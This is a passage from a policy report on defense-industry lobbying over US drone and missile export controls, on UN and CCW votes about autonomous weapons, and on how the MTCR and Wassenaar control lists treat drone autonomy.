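| General Atomics | $1.62 million (first quarter), $1.98 million (third quarter) | $2.27 million (first quarter) | Revenue not public |
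| RTX | About $13.8 million | – | About $140 |
| Lockheed Martin | $8.05 million (second half) | – | About $195 |

The last column is approximate. For Anduril and Shield AI, it uses a quarter of the revenue they project for 2026. For the primes, it compares a typical quarter's lobbying with second-quarter 2026 revenue, which was $20.1 billion at Lockheed Martin (2026) and $24.71 billion at RTX (AP, 2026). The RTX lobbying total comes from Congress.wiki's *RTX Corporation and Affiliates*, which adds up four reports ending in January 2026. Palantir's ratio would be lower if it included the company's civilian business.

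Anduril spends about twice as much on lobbying per dollar of revenue as Lockheed does. That doesn't mean it lobbies more aggressively, because any company that sells mainly to the government needs a Washington office, and the cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

The totals also don't show how much anyone spent on export rules. Anduril's $460,000 covers border towers and rocket motors as well as arms exports, while General Atomics lobbies on nuclear fusion and small satellites. Palantir (2025) listed Army intelligence programs and military data analysis for the third quarter of 2025, but nothing on exports. Shield AI named no issues in its latest filing. Of the three venture-built companies in the table, only Anduril has clearly disclosed lobbying on exports.

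US disclosure law doesn't cover lobbying in Berlin or Brussels, where Helsing's main regulators are, so American filings can't give a fair figure for Helsing's lobbying.

### Other ways to reach officials

Anduril was already lobbying Congress, the Pentagon, the State Department and the National Security Council on "policies and regulations regarding the ITAR and EAR" in the first quarter of 2025, according to its *Lobbying Report* (2025). By the second quarter of 2026 it had added the Commerce Department, which was not on its list for the first, third or fourth quarters of 2025. Such filings list topics and agencies but not the changes a company asked for.

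Trade groups let competitors lobby together, and a member can support a request without putting its own name on it. Lockheed Martin publishes a list of the national trade associations to which it pays at least $25,000 a year, along with the nondeductible part of its dues, which is roughly the part that pays for lobbying. In its *Political Disclosures*, the company also names export policy among its own lobbying topics. The dues show that Lockheed helps pay for joint lobbying, but not which export changes the groups sought with its money.

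Companies can also comment on proposed rules, but their comments could not have influenced the text of the Commerce Department's January 2026 drone rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), the rule took effect on January 20 and the comment period ran until February 19. Government records list 13 comments in one place and 14 in another. The comments could have influenced the broader August rule, but the order of events doesn't show that they did, since President Trump had already told the department in June 2025 to ease these controls.

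Companies may not give their own money to federal candidates, so their employees give through a political action committee (PAC) or directly. Lockheed's employee PAC contributed about $1.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to NOTUS's *Defense Contractors Pump Big Money Into Congressional Campaign Accounts Amid Iran War*. That was about a quarter of the total from PACs tied to 11 defense contractors, including Anduril. Anduril's PAC spent only $27,551 in the first half of 2025, according to ProPublica's *Anduril Industries, Inc. Political Action Committee (Anduril Pac)*.

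Anduril's executives and other donors linked to the company give far more outside the PAC than through it. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks political money from the technology industry, counts $2.2 million in Anduril-linked contributions to 197 recipients. The Republican National Committee received $250,000 of it, and fundraising committees for Senate and House Republicans received about $200,000 each.

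Investors give larger sums. Peter Thiel, whose firm Founders Fund is one of Anduril's leading backers, gave $15 million to a group supporting the 2022 Senate campaign of JD Vance, now vice president. There is no public evidence that the money affected an export decision, and Thiel had other reasons to support Vance, who once worked for him.

Anduril has also hired people who used to run the export system. Gregory Kausner, its senior vice president for global defense, worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which reviews large arms sales. He was later a deputy assistant secretary of state and deputy director of the Pentagon agency that manages Foreign Military Sales. His current job includes discussing exports with federal officials, but he isn't among the six in-house lobbyists Anduril named for the second quarter of 2026. That may be proper, since the law generally requires employees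 to register only if they spend at least a fifth of their time lobbying, but the filings therefore leave out some of the company's contacts with government.

The companies also hire former government staff through outside lobbying firms. Cornerstone Government Affairs (2026) reported $60,000 in fees from Anduril for the first quarter. Its lobbyists for Anduril include a former chief of staff to Senator Chris Coons and a former special assistant to Marco Rubio, who now oversees arms export licenses as secretary of state. Cornerstone listed defense spending bills rather than export rules as the subject of its lobbying. RTX paid the same firm $60,000 in the previous quarter, according to Legis1.

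The primes and General Atomics recruit lobbyists in much the same way. Lockheed's 16 in-house lobbyists include former staff of the House Armed Services and Senate Intelligence committees, according to Legis1. One of General Atomics' lobbyists was the Air Force secretary's liaison to the Senate until 2024, and another used to lobby for Lockheed and RTX.

People also move from companies into government. Michael Obadal, a senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in 2025. Mark Esper, a former Raytheon lobbyist, was secretary of defense in 2019 and 2020.

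### Anduril's request for a reset

In June 2026 Brian Schimpf told the Financial Times that American export controls needed a "reset." He proposed keeping the existing rules for sales of advanced weapons such as the F-35 and loosening restrictions on low-cost weapons built with commercial technology, which allies would help produce and adapt to their own needs. He questioned whether the goals of protecting technology were still "correctly framed."

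A month earlier, *Regulatory Friendly Fire* (Kausner 2026) had set out a more detailed plan, in which Kausner acknowledged a commercial stake. He wants the president to fold ITAR into the Commerce Department's rules by executive order, and to put State and Commerce licensing staff in one office. Companies would use a single application form, and officials would have to answer by a deadline. Close allies would get a general authorization instead of applying for each license. The Pentagon would rewrite its technology security instructions to focus on the most advanced capabilities. Kausner says none of this needs a new law.

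The companies' best argument is that export licensing is too slow for software-based weapons. Kausner writes that makers update these weapons in weeks, while export licenses take months. If Russia learns to jam a drone that the United States has already sold to an ally, the drone may be useless for the months the ally waits for permission to receive a fix, and the delay does little to protect American technology.

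Price is harder to defend as a way of deciding which weapons need less control. Schimpf didn't specify what counts as low-cost. The Barracuda-500M is cheap for a cruise missile, but a buyer could do great damage with a thousand of them. Cheap weapons can also contain sensitive software, and an enemy that captured an inexpensive drone running Lattice might learn something about a more expensive system.

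Kausner also defines the purpose of export controls too narrowly, as protecting American technology, when the law also restricts how buyers use weapons. His plan would have officials audit close partners less and concentrate on the diversion of weapons to hostile countries, but it contains no new safeguard against misuse by the buyer. He doesn't list the countries that would qualify as close partners. The risk of misuse is modest if they are Britain and Poland, but much larger if they include the United Arab Emirates.

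| What Anduril asked for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fold ITAR into the Commerce rules | The two sets of rules remain separate |
| Put licensing staff in one office | State and Commerce still run separate systems |
| General authorization for close allies | Australia and Britain already had a broad exemption; most allies still need licenses |
| Treat commercial products as civilian until someone modifies them for military use | The August 2026 rule does this for many drones, but a military feature can trigger stricter review |
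| Looser rules for low-cost weapons | No general exemption based on price |
| More production by allies | Still needs approval for each agreement |

The August rule comes closest to granting one of these requests. Anduril lobbied the Commerce Department on export rules in the spring, and Kausner argued in May that trusted partners should be able to buy the unmodified version of a product commercially. But the department was already carrying out the 2025 executive order, and makers of small camera drones gained more from the rule than Anduril did. The timing is consistent with some influence on the details, but the evidence does not support a stronger conclusion.

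Anduril had also lobbied on arms sales for at least a year before Trump issued the America First Arms Transfer Strategy in February 2026. The strategy promised to encourage new defense companies, which presumably suited Anduril, but its focus on domestic production did not fit Schimpf's call for allied production. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) says past sales followed "the priorities of our partners" at the expense of American factories. IGCC (2026), a University of California research institute, expects future sales to advance American industrial goals rather than respond to what allies want.

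Kausner credits the administration with promoting arms sales but says reform should go further, because the strategy leaves the regulations largely unchanged. Anduril probably did not shape the strategy, since a few months later it still had to ask for the main changes it wanted. Schimpf said he saw openness to a different approach at the "political level," which falls short of a commitment.

Many others also want allied production. In June 2026 a coalition representing 28 American defense partners asked Congress to make it easier to buy American weapons and build them jointly, according to NOTUS's *Foreign Defense Partners Want Congress to Speed Up Arms Sales*. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had used up the partners' stocks and slowed resupply from the United States. Greenwalt, a former Pentagon industrial policy official, had earlier urged senators to grant allies a broad ITAR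 waiver and more chances to produce weapons together. The Heritage Foundation's *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States* also calls for fewer restrictions on trade with allies. If Washington agrees to more allied production, it will be hard to tell how much Anduril contributed to the decision.

### General Atomics and the missile rules

There is a stronger case that General Atomics influenced policy. It has lobbied in Washington since at least 2003. The first Trump administration relaxed the MTCR rules for slower drones in 2020. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reported that major American weapons makers had lobbied for years for easier exports of large drones.

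General Atomics was still lobbying Congress, the State Department and the armed forces on the MTCR and on Foreign Military Sales of drones in the first quarter of 2025, according to its own report (General Atomics, 2025). Trump's order to reconsider the MTCR limits came on April 9, just after that quarter ended.

In July, Republicans and Democrats introduced the Leading Exports of Aerial Drones (LEAD) Act, which would require officials to treat certain large drones as crewed aircraft rather than missiles. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, a sponsor, said the bill would apply the process the government uses for "exporting U.S. military aircraft like the F-16" (Magill, 2025, *Congress Moves to Fast-Track U.S. Military Drone Production and Exports*). He said approvals could take four or five years. According to Legis1, General Atomics lobbied for changes to the MTCR classification that summer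 and stood to benefit from the bill.

In September, the State Department made nearly the same change as requested and used the same comparison with fighter aircraft. Anduril cannot point to a decision that matches its own requests nearly as closely.

Officials had other reasons to make the change, chiefly competition with China and Turkey. Saudi Arabia was already asking for drones, and allies in Europe and the Pacific had expressed interest, according to Al-Monitor. Rival drone makers also stood to gain. General Atomics's lobbying probably helped keep officials and lawmakers aware of the issue, but an administration eager to sell more weapons might have made the same decision without it.

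The company kept lobbying after September. General Atomics (2026) reported $2.27 million in lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2026, 40 percent more than a year earlier, and again listed the MTCR among the issues it lobbied on. The LEAD Act would make the new policy harder to reverse, but the bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *LEAD Act of 2025*.

The bill is also limited to reusable drones on the MTCR's control list. It would help exports of the MQ-9, and perhaps of Anduril's uncrewed jet, Fury, but not of single-use weapons such as the Altius or the Barracuda. General Atomics wants the government to stop treating its drones as missiles. Anduril can't make that argument for a missile, so it cites low cost and commercial technology instead.

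### Where startups and primes agree

Startups and primes both benefit from faster export approvals, and one company can win a customer abroad without taking business from another. Congress has helped both groups by requesting a review of weapons that buyers can now get only through Foreign Military Sales. According to Legis1, the review is supposed to identify items that companies could sell directly instead. Primes probably have more to gain, because they make more of the sensitive weapons that the government restricts to that program.

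Schimpf's proposal could strain this alliance. He would leave Lockheed's most important export, the F-35, under the old rules while cheaper products moved through export review faster. A government with a limited budget might then choose weapons that come with fewer conditions. The primes also make some cheap weapons, including RTX's Coyote interceptor, so they might ask for the same treatment rather than oppose the proposal.

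In procurement, startups and primes are more often opponents, because one company usually wins a Pentagon contract at another's expense. Anduril lobbies on how the Pentagon buys weapons, and it benefits when officials use fast, flexible contracts. According to Legis1, RTX also says it wants faster purchasing, but in a form that doesn't disadvantage established primes. RTX has also lobbied on bid protests, the formal challenges that losing companies bring against contract awards, according to Congress.wiki's *RTX Corporation and Affiliates*.

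In December 2025 Schimpf accused established contractors of planning to "fight dirty," after a series of reports about drone crashes and failed tests at Anduril. Albergotti, who interviewed him, notes that Reuters based its account on more than a dozen people, including former Anduril employees and military officials. The company's test failures are enough to explain the coverage, though hostile competitors may have enjoyed it. Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg also reportedly wondered aloud in 2025 whether Anduril was "a real company" or only made "toys."

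## Whether international norms on AI-enabled weapons have shifted

At the United Nations, support for new rules on autonomous weapons was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, but the United States had switched from voting for such resolutions to voting against them. Expectations about drone exports have changed more. Most of that change began before Anduril, Shield AI or Helsing had sold much abroad, so it is hard to attribute to these firms.

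### A test for norm change

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how a norm spreads in three stages. First, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs persuade some governments that a practice is wrong. If enough governments agree, a "cascade" follows, in which others join largely to protect their reputations. In the last stage, governments follow the norm out of habit and rarely argue about it.

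They estimate that the cascade usually starts once about a third of states have adopted the norm, or roughly 64 of the UN's 193 members today. It also matters which states adopt it, because the norm can't achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states. Britain and France were critical to the campaign against landmines, one of the paper's main examples, because both had produced mines.

The paper is about new norms, but an old norm can weaken through a similar process in reverse. A powerful government argues for an exception, other governments do the same, and eventually nobody objects.

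This suggests four signs of a shift.

| Sign | Armed drone exports | Human control of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Formal positions | Other MTCR partners adopt the looser American policy | Governments change sides in UN votes |
| Official reasons | Exporters cite competition where they once cited exceptional need | Governments argue that an attack doesn't need human judgment |
| Conduct | More governments sell large armed drones | More armies let weapons choose their own targets |
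| Need to justify | Sellers stop explaining their sales, and other states stop objecting | Armies stop denying that a machine chose the target |

Conduct alone is the weakest sign that norms have shifted. Attributing a shift to a company takes more evidence. The company must have been active before the change, and its influence should have left some trace, such as an argument that officials later repeated or a sale that other exporters cited as a precedent.

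### Restraint on armed drone exports

Restraint in selling armed drones was always largely American. According to SIPRI, China delivered 153 armed drones to 13 countries from 2014 to 2018, while the United States delivered five, all to Britain. China isn't a partner in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), so these sales broke no commitment under it. But they meant that a government Washington had refused could usually buy a similar drone from China.

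The Obama administration tried to make its restraint an international norm. In October 2016 the United States and more than 40 other governments issued a joint declaration on armed drones, which called on exporters to consider a buyer's record on human rights and the laws of war. China and Israel, both important exporters, did not join, and the follow-up talks never produced agreed standards.

Israel had been exporting loitering munitions since the 1990s, when it sold the Harpy to China. In 2004, as Israel was preparing to service the weapons, the United States objected to China having them, not to their autonomy.

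Turkey changed the armed drone market more than any other country. Its Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, too little to fall under Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime, so Turkey could export it without reinterpreting the regime's rules. More than 30 countries have bought the TB2 from Baykar, a family company without venture investors. A smaller Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, may have been the first to attack targets without human control. In 2021, UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used weapons of this type that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The report did not establish that one had selected and killed anyone on its own.

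Some governments did object to Turkey's conduct. In April 2021 Canada canceled permits for the camera systems used on the TB2, after finding that Turkey had passed Canadian equipment to Azerbaijan for its war with Armenia. Canada objected to who had received the cameras, but did not claim that armed drones were improper exports.

The US government reinterpreted the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2020 and 2025, and its reasons for allowing sales changed as well. It had once usually justified a sale as an exception for a close ally, but by 2025 officials were openly citing lost markets.

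No other MTCR partner appears to have announced the American reading as its own policy. Turkey, a partner, has come closest to following it in practice. Its Akinci drone can carry more than 1,300 kg, far above the Category I threshold, and in 2023 Baykar agreed to sell it to Saudi Arabia in a deal that included production there. But the Akinci first flew in December 2019, before either American change, so those changes can't have prompted Turkey to build it, though they may have made the sale easier to defend.

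The norm against exporting large armed drones has weakened, though only one partner has formally changed its policy. The expectation that exporters are accountable for the buyers they arm has weakened less. The United Arab Emirates, for example, denies arming Sudan's Rapid Support Forces rather than defending the practice, which suggests that it expects other governments to condemn such support.

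Venture-backed firms had little part in either development, because the drones they exported were too small to need the looser rules.

### Ukraine and China revise their export rules

Ukraine effectively banned arms exports in 2022 to keep weapons for its own forces. It began to reopen the trade in spring 2026 under a framework called "Drone Deals," according to Livingstone (2026), in *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs*. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the military would take what it needed and only the surplus would go abroad. Some production lines had up to 50 percent spare capacity. By mid-May, Ukraine had signed four bilateral export contracts and was pursuing about 20 more, in the Middle East and elsewhere.

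It had also drafted a memorandum with the State Department to bring Ukrainian drone technology into joint ventures in the United States. The memorandum would open the first legal channel for selling Ukrainian weapons there since the ban.

This is a large change in conduct but weak evidence that the norm has changed. Ukraine had feared that manufacturers would sell abroad at higher prices instead of supplying its own army, and that fear eased as production grew. It had never argued that selling drones was wrong. Livingstone reports that foreign funding for Ukraine's arms industry rose from about $600 million in 2024 to $6.1 billion in 2025. The change mainly gives Anduril and Helsing new competitors with far more combat experience.

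China moved in a different direction, though not consistently. New controls on drones with both civilian and military uses took effect on November 18, 2026. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes them as tighter for riskier items and simpler for common civilian ones.

| Chinese export | Main threshold | Requirement from November 18, 2026 |
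|---|---|---|
| Long-endurance drone | Three hours or more, beyond the operator's natural sight | License |
| Medium-endurance drone | 30 minutes to three hours, able to handle gusts of about 46 km/h | Certificate, after filing information before each shipment |
| Spraying drone | Tank of more than 80 liters, with autonomous flight control | Government authorization |
| Jet engine made for controlled drones | Thrust of at least 400 newtons | Government authorization |
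| Radio equipment made for controlled drones | Lets one ground station control more than 10 aircraft | Government authorization |

The US Commerce Department adopted the same three-hour threshold in August, but Chinese exporters must still report each shipment of wind-resistant drones that fall below it. The two governments therefore agree on which civilian drones are sensitive but disagree about how closely to monitor the rest.

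The radio threshold comes closer to regulating autonomy than limits on range or payload do, since a person directing 11 drones has to leave much of the flying to software. But it doesn't regulate whether those drones may choose targets. China licenses military drones separately, so the change doesn't restrict the armed drones it sells to foreign air forces.

China's commerce ministry said the measures would protect national security and meet non-proliferation obligations, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The ministry did not mention foreign startups. Competition with the United States and the use of Chinese parts by both sides in Ukraine are more obvious motives. Controls on autopilots and engines also give Beijing some power over the many foreign drone makers that depend on these parts.

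### Votes on autonomous weapons

UN member states have voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes later. The resolutions aren't binding, but the votes require governments to take a public position.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Main request |
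|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Informal consultations |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Finish drafting elements of an agreement, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | – | "Advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The number of committee votes in favor differed by only one between 2023 and 2026, even though the request had grown from a report to negotiations. Most governments were evidently willing to support a stronger text, although a vote to start talks commits them to little.

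Between 2023 and 2024, the countries voting no changed more than the vote totals did. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024) lists Belarus, India, Mali and Russia as the four votes against in the full UN General Assembly in 2023. China, Israel, Turkey and the UAE were among those abstaining. In 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no, and India abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

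The United States voted yes in both years, then no in 2025. It voted no again in October 2026, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. It also supported a separate resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a later version in 2025, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

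Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states all abstained in 2024, though none had abstained the year before. All six border Russia or Ukraine, and they may have been reluctant to endorse limits on a weapon they might need. Total abstentions in the full Assembly fell from 15 to 7 the next year, so at least eight of the 2024 abstainers changed position.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention restricts particular kinds of weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Decisions need consensus, so any party can block a new protocol, and the most recent protocol dates from 2003.

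From 2024 to 2026, an expert group drafted elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. A year later, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

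The text agreed at the UN talks on AI weapons was weaker than the draft. American and Russian diplomats forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They also removed language on ethics and on weapons working in "predictable" and "reliable" ways. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that this happened in a closed meeting on the last day. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits.

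The Post noted that some of the deleted provisions resembled parts of the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. The United States therefore seems to have objected more to an international commitment than to the practices. That could change if the overdue revision of the directive also drops those provisions.

The CCW's parties met again from November 16 to 21, 2026, for a review conference, held about every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Russia held up the opening day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

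*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the final night. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. Supporters first gave up the word "protocol," which would have made clear that the result was legally binding. At about 2 a.m. the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly rejected both, and they were gone by 3:30. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument."

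The expert group now has until 2028 to write that instrument. Governments will then decide whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a "significant step forward," but the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments have now missed.

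| | Position on a binding treaty | Recent votes | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | For in 2023 and 2024, against in 2025 and 2026 | Voluntary guidelines are better |
| Russia | Opposed | Against every year | Existing laws of war already apply |
| China | In favor of one in principle, with a narrow ban | Abstained in 2023 and 2024, not among the opponents in 2026 | Only the most extreme weapons are unacceptable |

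China supports a ban, but only a narrow one. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it proposed prohibiting weapons that meet all five of its criteria: they are lethal, operate without any human involvement, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed their makers' expectations. No army would want such a weapon, and neither the Harpy nor a fully autonomous version of Helsing's HX-2 would clearly fall under the ban.

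Russia objects to the General Assembly's involvement as well as to a treaty. In its *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the foreign ministry said the resolution pursued an "unacceptable goal." Russia has long argued that these talks belong in the CCW, where it has a veto. It used that veto in November to prevent negotiations.

Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support or are open to a binding agreement. That is well above the one-third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a cascade to start, but the critical states are missing. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would cover few of the weapons it was meant to restrain. Norms against landmines and cluster munitions spread without most of the great powers, though, and supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as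 supporters of those two bans did.

Military practice has changed more than the positions governments endorse. Automatic target recognition has become routine in Ukraine. Activists told the Associated Press that militaries had used drones able to attack independently, but only in a few places. Governments that want more autonomy in weapons still rarely argue that humans should have no control. The dispute is over how much control the law should require, which suggests that the basic expectation of some human control survives.

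### Voluntary commitments

The United States launched a voluntary alternative in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, test them, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The declaration has no rule on exports, so a government can endorse it and sell an autonomous weapon to a country that hasn't.

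Washington announced the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, signed a modest call to action there. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final text, and the United States and China both declined.

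The fall from 61 governments to 35 is the clearest sign of weakening support in any of these forums. It probably reflects politics more than changed views about weapons. Reuters reported that delegates blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe for some governments' reluctance to sign. Germany, Britain, France and Ukraine did sign.

### Traces of the companies

There is little public evidence that arms makers influenced the UN talks. In 2023 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons from industry as well as governments and campaigners. His 2024 report does not appear to include a submission from Anduril, Shield AI or Helsing. No official quoted in the Associated Press or Jurist reports on the 2026 conference cited a company.

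The summits were more open to business. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, spoke at the Hague summit and urged Western countries to learn from the use of AI in Ukraine. His appearance shows that a venture-built company had access to officials. The signed text was still a general promise to use military AI responsibly, and nothing in it can be traced to Palantir.

Palmer Luckey's comparison of autonomous weapons with landmines also repeats an earlier argument by the US government. In March 2018, when Luckey's company Anduril was nine months old, the United States submitted a paper to the Geneva talks arguing that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more discriminating.

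The absence of public statements by companies is weak evidence about their private influence. Much of the 2026 negotiation took place in private, and a company that agrees with its government does not need to attend the talks in Geneva. None of Anduril's lobbying disclosures in Washington is known to mention the UN talks.

### Whether the companies lead or follow

The argument that venture-backed firms helped cause any shift in norms starts with their investors. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a backer of the startup Rebellion Defense, chaired the US government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 advised against supporting a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. This is the clearest example of someone with venture interests helping to write an official position on these weapons. But the United States had already opposed a ban for several years,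 so the commission reinforced an existing policy.

The companies may also have given governments more to lose by accepting limits. A government that could build only a few autonomous weapons would give up little by signing a treaty. Once Anduril can offer thousands of cheap drones that differ from autonomous weapons by a software setting, a binding rule threatens a large program and its jobs. Some officials, including Pete Hegseth and Marco Rubio, have also adopted the industry's language about cheap, quickly produced weapons. If Schwarz is right that investors' habits spread to the military, we would expect this kind of influence even when no company representative is present.

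The timing of the US votes and the positions of other countries weaken that reasoning. The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024, when Anduril was already a multibillion-dollar company with foreign customers. It switched its vote in 2025, after a change of administration. Russia, Belarus and North Korea, which also opposed the resolutions, have no comparable startups, and Russia did more than any other government to stop negotiations.

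Where the companies are based doesn't predict how governments vote either. Germany is home to Helsing and Quantum Systems, but it did not oppose or abstain on the 2023 and 2024 resolutions. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of a Guardian report, says that Germany, France and Britain also resisted a binding commitment in November. If so, Germany is less enthusiastic about a treaty than its votes suggest. But Germany and France proposed a nonbinding declaration in 2017, four years before Helsing was founded.

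On October 29, 2026, the day of the vote on autonomous weapons, the United States was the only country to oppose a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which passed by 178 votes to 1. Governments had adopted the same resolution by consensus every year from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). Drone startups had no evident stake in that text, so the Trump administration's general distrust of UN arms agreements explains both votes better than lobbying by Anduril would. South Korea's East Asia Institute reached a similar conclusion about the September talks, pointing to the administration's skepticism about international oversight of AI and Russia's distrust of Western-led rules, according to ifeng's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026).

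The war in Ukraine explains much of the change in Europe. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Venture funds had no stake in these withdrawals, since landmines are an old and simple weapon. The same fear probably helps explain why four of the five countries abstained in a 2024 vote on autonomous weapons. Poland voted ten months before its state arms group signed a first agreement with Anduril.

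Turkish, Israeli and Chinese manufacturers had built an international market for armed drones and loitering munitions before any venture-backed firm was a significant seller. By the time the startups entered, these manufacturers had already changed the market's practices, and a war had made more governments want to buy.

The companies could still have more effect on future norms. Anduril's planned factories in Poland and the UAE would give both countries a direct financial interest in exporting AI-enabled weapons, and governments tend to resist limits on what they sell. The UAE abstained from voting on autonomous weapons in 2023 but not in 2024. If it abstains again or votes against limits once its factory is exporting drones, that would be better evidence of the companies' influence than anything in the voting record so far.

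## What export control regimes would need to change

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) classifies drones by range and payload. Under these criteria, General Atomics' MQ-9, Anduril's Altius 600M and Helsing's HX-2 fall into three different classes. None would change class if a software update let it choose its own targets.

### Three drones and two control lists

The MQ-9 can carry about 1,700 kg and fly about 1,850 km, according to the US Air Force. Both figures are well above the Category I thresholds of 500 kg and 300 km. The recent American reinterpretation didn't change the regime's text, which still puts the MQ-9 in its strictest class.

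The Altius 600M weighs at most 12 kg, so it can't come close to carrying a 500 kg payload. But Category II includes any complete drone that can fly 300 km, whatever its payload. The Altius meets that threshold if Anduril's published range of 440 km is right, but not if the 200 km reported in the Taiwanese press is. The regime defines range as the longest one-way distance a drone can cover on its most fuel-efficient flight, which favors Anduril's figure. The HX-2, with a range of about 100 km and a payload of 4 kg, is below every range and payload threshold.

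The MTCR could still apply to an HX-2 in unusual cases. The Congressional Research Service notes that partner governments must have "catch-all" controls, which require a license for an unlisted item once the government has warned the exporter that someone may use it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. One MTCR entry also covers drones of any range that can navigate by themselves or fly beyond the operator's sight, but only if they have a spraying system that holds more than 20 liters.

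The Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list covers all three drones because their makers designed them for military use. It sets no minimum range, payload or degree of autonomy. Wassenaar's numerical thresholds for drones are on its separate dual-use list and apply to how long a civilian drone can fly and whether it can take off in strong gusts.

| | MQ-9 | Altius 600M | HX-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | About 1,850 km | 440 km (Anduril's figure) | About 100 km |
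| Payload | About 1,700 kg | A few kilograms | 4 kg |
| MTCR | Category I | Category II | Not listed |
| Wassenaar munitions list | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Change if software chose the targets | None | None | None |

Autonomous weapons are therefore subject to export licensing. But a manufacturer would cite the same list entry for an HX-2 that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't, and neither list requires officials to treat the two differently.

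The MTCR also assesses each missile separately. Twelve of Anduril's Barracuda-500 missiles could together carry about 540 kg over 900 km, at a target price of $2.4 million for the set, and each would be in Category II. Assessing missiles individually makes sense for the regime's original purpose, since nobody can divide a nuclear warhead among 12 missiles, but less so for conventional war, where 12 small warheads can do more damage than one large one.

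A government can define a controlled item by what its software does, as some American rules already do. The US Munitions List has an entry for uncrewed submarines that operate on their own for long periods, and another for flight control systems that let a group of drones coordinate their movements or targeting.

### Updates after delivery

An American company generally needs approval under ITAR to send a weapon's software update abroad, and German law also requires licenses for military software. But a long-term support agreement may describe future updates only in general terms, so the same agreement could cover both a fix for a faulty camera and an update that lets a drone attack without human approval. These agreements are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how precisely officials write them.

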